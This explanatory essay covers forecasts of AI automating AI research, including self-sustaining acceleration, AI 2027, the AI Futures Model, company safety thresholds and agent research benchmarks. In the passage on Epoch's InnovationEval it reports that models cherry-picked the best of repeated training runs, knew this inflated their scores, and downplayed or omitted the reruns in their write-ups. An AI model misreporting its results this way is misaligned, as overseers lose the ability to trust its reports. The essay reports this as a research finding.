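AI could make progress faster without setting off a loop in which each improvement brings a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues call the latter a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even though the company adds no people, training compute or other outside inputs. Unlike most earlier work, their test doesn't require AI to do all of the research. It multiplies three quantities:

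- the return to research, r
- the percentage increase in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%
- the percentage increase in capabilities when software efficiency rises by 1%

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. To quantify this, they measure capabilities with Epoch's capability index. They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling training compute adds about 7 points to a model's score on the index, and they assume that tripling software efficiency does the same. To produce the next tripling of efficiency, those 7 points must therefore triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

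Cunningham and colleagues estimate that uplift has actually grown by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any uplift. If uplift has since risen to the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, it grew by 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger and could pass that threshold soon.

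The comparison between 9% and 15% is rougher than the gap suggests. An uplift of 4 covers labour only and is probably too high. Converting it into research effort with Greenblatt's exponent lowers the 9% to about 5%. The threshold could also be too high. If software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as one estimate has it, while effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% but above the 5%.

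An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift reached only 1.5 over the first ten points and then rose to 4 over the last six, labour productivity grew by 18% per point over those six. In terms of research effort, that is still only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

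Even a loop that passes the test may not last, because AI speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that one free would halve the total cost, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt, and expect it where results are easy to check.

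METR saw something similar when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work on the same problem cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and its returns fell much more slowly.

Software progress may also depend on training compute in a way that simple calculations leave out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop improving capabilities soon after a company stopped scaling up its training runs. They add that researchers may have found these improvements because they expected training runs to keep growing, and that a company short of chips would look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

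## Forecasts that turn task length into research speed

Converting a task score into a pace of AI progress takes several steps, each with its own guesses, and some forecasters skip most of them. They pick a capability level, such as an AI that can do all of a company's coding, and directly estimate how fast research would go once a company had it. They usually predict when AI will reach that level by extending the trend in time horizons.

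The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

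### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. With a superhuman coder, a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 AI agents per human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of research. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher.

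| Milestone | Median date | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Software speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 (1.5 to 10), or 0 with 15% probability | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 |

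A simulation then raises the speedup gradually across each gap. If the speedup grows exponentially with progress, from a at one milestone to b at the next, a gap that would take people T years takes

calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

This gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16 years for the three gaps, close to the simulated medians. So 118 years of human research fit into about one year. The result depends heavily on the speedups. If a superhuman coder made software progress only 2 times faster and a superhuman researcher 5 times, the first gap would take 1.3 years instead of 0.4.

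### Where the speedups came from

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, while waiting for experiments and deciding what to run next hardly speed up. They then guess at how a company could use the faster coding. Giving all the chips to one team at a time makes research 1.5 to 3 times faster, running smaller experiments 1.2 to 2 times, wasting less compute 1.2 to 2 times, and running more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5 times. They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying everything together gives a speedup of 5.8 times, and they settle on 5, which they call "just a guess".

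Estimates based on researcher uplift range widely around that guess. If coding was half the job and becomes 100 times faster, uplift is 2 under Amdahl's law, 10 under Cobb-Douglas, and 50 with an elasticity of 2. Under Greenblatt's rule, those correspond to software speedups of 1.5, 3.5 and 8.6.

They multiplied factors in the same way for the superhuman researcher and got 417, which they thought was too high, so they used two other methods instead.

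In one estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland start by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times faster, so each hour of work has a thirtieth of the compute. Six AI safety researchers had estimated in a Slack poll how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at leading companies needs more compute, then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got an overall speedup of 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave a speedup of 26.

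The other uses a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who estimated how fast AI would progress if 30 AI copies of every employee each worked 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, averaging about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average, because it measured overall progress rather than software progress, and multiplied by the same 2.5 to get 24.

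They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, but both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from asking eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best. The answer to the compute question also matters a lot. A drop to 40% speed implies a labour exponent of about 0.6, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one-third, researchers working 30 times faster would make progress about 3 times faster, rather than 7.

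The survey of five employees also gives a reason to distrust the superhuman coder's figure of 5, which comes from multiplying estimates for separate sources of speedup. When the survey asked about such sources, including better debugging and smaller experiments, the employees' answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of the overall speedup.

The times for people working alone are no more certain. The 4-year estimate combines guesses about whether the coder would lack only some training, need much more compute, or need a scientific breakthrough. The 19-year estimate assumes that people would need about 10 years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher and 5 more to reach the superhuman researcher, which multiplies total research by 1.5. Going twice as far from there multiplies the total by 1.5², or 2.25, which adds 19 years to the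 first 15. If the 5 years were 10, the 19 would become 60.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, a single model covering the path from present-day AI to superintelligence. It begins with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time horizons to a chosen length and assumes the automated coder arrives when AI reaches that length.

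Kokotajlo's median for that length was three years at 80% success. The 80% agent has a one-hour horizon at that success rate, which is 12.6 doublings short, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching three years would take 5.8 years. It would take 3.4 years if the required length were one month, and 8.1 if it were 100 years. Kokotajlo raised both possibilities, and METR's data doesn't show which length is right.

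The trend may not stay exponential either. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the group expects doublings to get easier. The 5.8 years become 3.4 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10.6 if each takes 10% more. The group's actual model uses effective compute rather than months. Kokotajlo reports that switching to a plain exponential moved his forecast for an automated coder five years later, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about 4 months brought it back to 2030.

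The group also changed how it models the speedup of research before full automation. The older model interpolated on a logarithmic scale, so halfway to a milestone with a speedup of 5, the speedup was already 2.2. The group later found that a bug had inflated the intermediate values and that the interpolation was too optimistic. In the new model, coding tasks complement each other, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. If coding is half the job, an AI that automates half of the coding gives an uplift of only 1.33 under Amdahl's law and a software speedup of about 1.2.

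With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated, partly because the group had earlier left out diminishing returns. Accounting for experiment compute, slower growth in compute and staff, and new parameter estimates added one year each.

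Research taste, which the model tracks separately from coding, mainly determines what happens after the automated coder. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it still helps when chips are scarce and extra code no longer helps. The group estimates how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher does. It also estimates how fast AI's taste will improve, based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

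Taste can sustain an acceleration by itself only if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings it doesn't, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The new model still gives a 38% chance that the doublings get faster.

### A model with eight parameters

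Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to time horizons. The parameter that sets how much easier or harder each horizon doubling gets could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's own model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. Its two equations are

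growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. People do only the tasks AI can't, so uplift is 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 99%.

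The share f approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the model doesn't include research taste as a separate factor. Kwa meant these choices to be conservative. His labour exponent α is also low, between about 0.1 and 0.35. With the same chips and staff, an AI that does 99% of research tasks would therefore speed up software progress only 1.6 to 5 times.

The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032, largely because compute keeps growing. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But his parameter values are educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. He also couldn't test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

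Kwa's objection to time horizons is convincing, since nobody can observe the horizon of a system that replaces all coders until one exists. He would rather start from current uplift, which has a definite value today. But estimates of that value in METR's studies range from 1.04 to 11.6, depending on the people and the measure, so starting from uplift mostly replaces uncertainty about the end point with uncertainty about the starting point.

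### Asking people for odds

METR tried a different conversion in August 2025. In the pilot *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) for the odds of a threefold acceleration, then for the odds assuming AI had passed a particular test.

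A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Both groups thought progress in post-training was more likely to accelerate sharply than growth in physical compute.

If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. METR emphasises that the two groups converged, but the experts' median hardly changed, so nearly all of the convergence came from the superforecasters.

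Beating people on RE-Bench would have changed little for either group. RE-Bench is METR's set of machine learning research tasks, each about a day long, and the hypothetical score was roughly the average of the best human results. Many participants already expected AI to reach it by 2027, and a result that people expect can't raise their odds much. By the rules of probability,

odds of acceleration given the result ≤ odds of acceleration / odds of the result

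A superforecaster who gave acceleration an 8% chance and was 90% sure that AI would beat RE-Bench could raise the acceleration estimate to at most 8.9% after seeing it happen. If the same forecaster had given the RE-Bench result only a 50% chance, the limit would be 16%. One participant wrote that novelty and open-ended planning matter a lot for speeding up research and that RE-Bench doesn't capture them well. Another expected companies to train for the benchmark, perhaps unintentionally.

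Eighteen people are too few to support strong conclusions, and on several questions they disagreed by orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' 8% probably deserves less weight now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

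### What the forecasts implied for 2026

AI 2027 projected a software speedup of 1.9 by the end of 2026. For most of that year, this looked too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what the scenario had assumed at its start. AI Futures Project explained to a reader that when they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimated pace to 70–90% of the scenario's.

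Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times faster, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. If software supplies between half and two-thirds of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires a software speedup of 2.05 to 2.4, which is above 1.9.

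That lead could easily come from an error in the estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure for the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, the software speedup is only about 1.5 or 1.6, and the scenario is ahead of reality again. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

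Time horizons give the opposite result from the headline speedup. A central version of the AI 2027 trajectory had an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. The best models in METR's November update were reported to manage tasks of about one work week. If that is a 50% horizon, the usual ratio puts the 80% horizon at about a day. Naam found a gap in the same direction: at 80% success, the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times Google's, about three times the multiples for METR-style horizons. (The curve first published with AI 2027 also contained an error that made it too steep.)

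So AI 2027 seems to have overestimated task length in 2026 and, if METR's central estimate is right, underestimated research speed. Both errors are hard to explain with a model that derives research speed from task length. Either METR overestimated the speedup, or agents with fairly short horizons help research much more than the forecasters assumed. The second explanation is quite possible, since an agent that can't work unsupervised for three weeks may still write nearly all of a researcher's code.

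The AI Futures Model did worse at forecasting speed. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', it gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would speed up overall progress by a factor of at least 1.7.

Kwa's model missed by a similar amount, though his note gives no explicit forecast for 2026. He assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January. At the midpoints of his ranges, his equations give an uplift of 1.6 in January and about 2.3 in November. These uplifts fit his later estimates for Anthropic well. But because his labour exponent is low, an uplift of 2.3 gives a software speedup of about 1.2, while METR's central estimate implies 2.05 to 2.4.

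### How the authors changed their minds

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. These are the authors' median dates for an automated coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change, described in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came partly from data. New models stayed on METR's faster recent trend, so the authors shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

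By August, the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, would give spring 2030.

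Kokotajlo extrapolated time horizons, uplift and revenue and got very similar dates from each, which made him somewhat more confident. However, he chose the parameters for all three extrapolations, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

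To make this forecast, they partly reversed their model, so that research speed, previously its output, became one of its inputs. They kept only the simulations in which AI had made overall progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman researcher in those was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the median date later. Simpler extrapolations, including those of research taste and self-reported uplift, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because the model now takes research speed as an input, an error in METR's estimate of it directly affects the dates.

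Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but thinks people are reacting to them too quickly. He considers growth in experiment compute a likely cause of the acceleration, in which case the 1.7 figure overstates AI's contribution. He also points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI may automate AI research, but they expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow progress after that. METR's report contains no evidence against that expectation.

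## Speeding researchers up and replacing them

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by which workers an AI could replace, first a company's coders and then its researchers, and gives a speedup for each milestone. But a company can double its pace of research and still need all of its researchers, or automate its junior jobs without getting much faster.

### Twice the pace with nobody replaced

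Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of every researcher's work, and the researchers keep the last tenth, which is choosing what to try next and deciding whether to believe the results. If the AI's share takes none of their time, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 10. By Greenblatt's rule, software progress is then about 3.5 times as fast, and overall progress 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast. The AI still hasn't replaced any of the researchers, because without them nobody would choose the next experiment and the work would stop.

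METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* uses a similar case to criticise Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think this argument established it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, progress could speed up enormously before any system could do the whole job.

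Anthropic makes much the same point in *When AI builds itself*. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 20. That is probably optimistic, because somebody who used to make one decision about direction a day would now have to make twenty, just as carefully.

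Anthropic may be an example. Its capabilities progress roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, and Cotra describes its researchers as sped up about tenfold rather than redundant.

### A junior's job automated, with little speedup

Suppose an AI system can do everything a junior researcher does. If a company replaces its junior researchers with the same number of AI copies working at the same speed, its research goes exactly as fast as before and only the wage bill changes.

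The company could run more copies than it had juniors. If junior work has an exponent of 0.2 in a Cobb-Douglas model of research labour, running ten times as many copies as there were juniors raises labour by a factor of 10^0.2, or 1.58. By Greenblatt's rule, software progress is then 1.29 times as fast and overall progress 1.14 to 1.19 times as fast. If the copies also use a tenth of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, the overall speedup falls to between 1.11 and 1.15.

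Even this is generous, because in a Cobb-Douglas model, extra juniors can make up for scarce senior judgement. If senior staff can only think of enough good experiments to keep the original juniors busy, the additional copies add nothing.

### What the companies' thresholds ask for

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for automated AI research, some based on replacing researchers and others on the pace of research. Anthropic split its threshold in two in March 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One level was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the other was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration.

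Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) gave a single working definition of the threshold, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found the definition unclear, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July.

Under the July wording, the company can cross the threshold in either of two ways. One is for its models to become capable of replacing every research scientist and research engineer it employs, at no more than five times the cost. This is a much stronger condition than automating entry-level work. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which requires all of the following:

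- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained (over at least three model generations) before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

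In a footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow 3-fold a year, so effective compute grew 9-fold, and doubling the rate means growing 81-fold a year. If compute still grew 3-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of the old algorithmic progress in one. According to the footnote, doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough for that. By Greenblatt's rule, it takes an uplift of about 7.4.

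The July revision also made clear that the threshold compares the pace of progress with its earlier rate, not with what would have happened without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress without AI, and AI restores the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold. Whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, and the company wants to detect the start of a loop in which AI improves itself faster and faster. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

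The new wording requires a larger speedup than February's did. If the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped was 1.5 times as fast as the 2018–2024 average, Anthropic now has to reach three times that average instead of twice. But the new wording is also looser, because Anthropic has to count a doubling that it only expects, and AI's role in the doubling need only be plausible.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches the lower one if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the higher one if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September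 2025 has one level for pace, reached when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Its other level is for replacement, reached when AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

OpenAI's lower level is well below Anthropic's pace test, because giving every researcher an assistant at most doubles research labour, which by Greenblatt's rule makes overall progress 1.23 to 1.31 times as fast. OpenAI's higher level, five times the 2024 pace, is well above Anthropic's test.

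| Threshold | What it is about | Evidence it would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025: entry-level work | Replacement | Months of a junior's real assignments, with no more supervision than a junior gets |
| Anthropic, February 2026: two years of progress in one | Pace | A measure of progress from 2018 to 2024, and an estimate of what the model could add |
| Anthropic, July 2026: all research staff | Replacement | A costed research programme that runs without researchers |
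| Anthropic, July 2026: twice the fastest earlier rate | Pace | Capability scores over several model generations, and a breakdown of the causes |
| OpenAI, 2025: an assistant for everybody | Uplift | A trial comparing researchers who have AI with researchers who have a human assistant |
| OpenAI, 2025: superhuman scientist, or a generation in a fifth of the time | Replacement or pace | Head-to-head research against its best scientists, or several months of measured progress |
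| Google DeepMind, 2025: faster than in the past | Pace | A historical baseline, and a breakdown of the causes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: any AI research team | Replacement | Whole team projects done by AI, with their costs |

No company is likely to send all its researchers home to see what happens, so it has to judge full replacement from smaller tests. Pace is easier to observe, but a company that waits to observe a doubling has already been moving at the faster rate for some time. (Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its pace threshold.)

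### What counts as doing a junior's job

Anthropic describes a ladder of responsibility. New staff carry out tasks specified by others, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced staff are given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. If entry-level means the bottom of this ladder, a system could pass the test with no research judgement.

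In practice, according to METR, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4 (its label for an entry-level researcher) within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The answer depends on three months of other people's engineering as well as on the model, which makes the question harder to answer precisely. Anthropic says some of the 16 people it asked were judging the model against an easier or different threshold.

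The job also changes as AI improves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that people may move towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. If a company gives agents all its well-specified tasks, next year's juniors will do different work. An AI that can do everything a junior did in 2024 may therefore still be unable to do what a junior does now. A company could avoid this problem by comparing AI with the job as it was on a fixed date, as OpenAI does with its 2024 baseline.

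A job may be more than the sum of its tasks. Suppose a junior's week consists of forty one-hour coding tasks. If the agent that passes 80% of such tasks fails at random, its chance of getting through the week without a failure is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. It would have to pass 98.3% of the tasks to have an even chance. A week without failures is too strict a standard, because human juniors make mistakes every week too. But they usually notice some of their mistakes, ask for help, and have the task working by the end of the week. So an employer would want to know how the agent behaves after it fails, which a task score doesn't measure.

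*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standards they apply to human work, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The rubric gives partial credit, but an employer can't always use partly finished work. An article with a third of its requirements missing isn't ready to publish, and somebody has to find out which ones are missing.

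Supervision matters just as much. Juniors get plenty of it, so a system that needs some help could still count as a replacement. A reasonable rule would be that it can take up no more of other people's time than a junior does. If each task needs 15 minutes of briefing and review, an engineer spends ten hours supervising the 80% agent on the forty tasks and eight hours redoing the ones it failed. The engineer saves 22 hours, a speedup of 2.2, but the agent would not count as a replacement under this rule, because 18 hours a week is more of a colleague's time than an employer would accept from a junior.

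People still do a lot of steering. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. OpenAI's automated research intern also works under human direction. People may steer out of habit, so the systems might be able to do more by themselves. Finding out requires giving a system a whole project.

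### Agents given a whole project

In April 2026, Anthropic published a success. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest reference score was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the highest was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The result is the share of this gap that a method recovers:

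share recovered = (method's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents came up with hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another, and recovered 97%. They worked for 800 hours in total, and the computing cost about $18,000.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours, so 97% against 23% isn't a comparison of skill per hour, though the extra hours hardly matter to a company that can afford $18,000.

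The models did much worse on InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published. In this round, that method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours each on a graphics chip and a strong existing method to beat. Neither model had internet access.

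Under a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. However, it made training much slower, and at equal training times it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also wrote up their results misleadingly. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best ones. The best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about one and a half standard deviations through luck alone. Their transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

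Models still have trouble carrying out a good research idea, as well as coming up with one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 didn't either, even when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

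Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects, so the agents couldn't have read the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) says the study came from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, and that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs. Two projects is a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard on somebody who approaches it differently. But as in most research, the agents had no score to show them how they were doing.

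### Choosing the next experiment

Some tests measure only judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

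Anthropic chose these moments because the human had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how bad a researcher's choices would have to be before handing over the decisions paid off. If w is the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go wrong, the model wins

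0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of the time, which is above one half only when w is more than 68%. A researcher who went wrong that often probably wouldn't last long at Anthropic. As a second opinion, though, the same model could be very useful, provided that the researcher can tell when to take its advice. In that case it raises uplift and replaces nobody.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) ran the experiments instead of asking a judge. The benchmark has eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. The baseline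 for each task was the best expert attempt.

They measure taste by how little computing it takes to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multipliers of the leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

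If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a company's own research, it would be like having 2.3 times the chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, software progress would then be 1.45 times as fast. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model. The chance that better taste alone could sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%.

Gains on the benchmark probably won't carry over fully to real research. The tasks run on a single chip, and scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which is a large part of research taste. The models were still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result, while in the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results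 varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. None of the human submissions contained a newly invented component either, so the tasks may not require invention.

### Why the results point different ways

Better models don't explain why Anthropic's agents did so well and Epoch's so badly. If anything, Epoch used newer ones.

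Part of the explanation may be whether the agents had a score to work towards. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data on four of their tasks. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, so the lower figures probably understate how the models compare with people. If the effect is real, it helps explain why Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly. But the agents in Epoch's test did have a score, and they still did badly.

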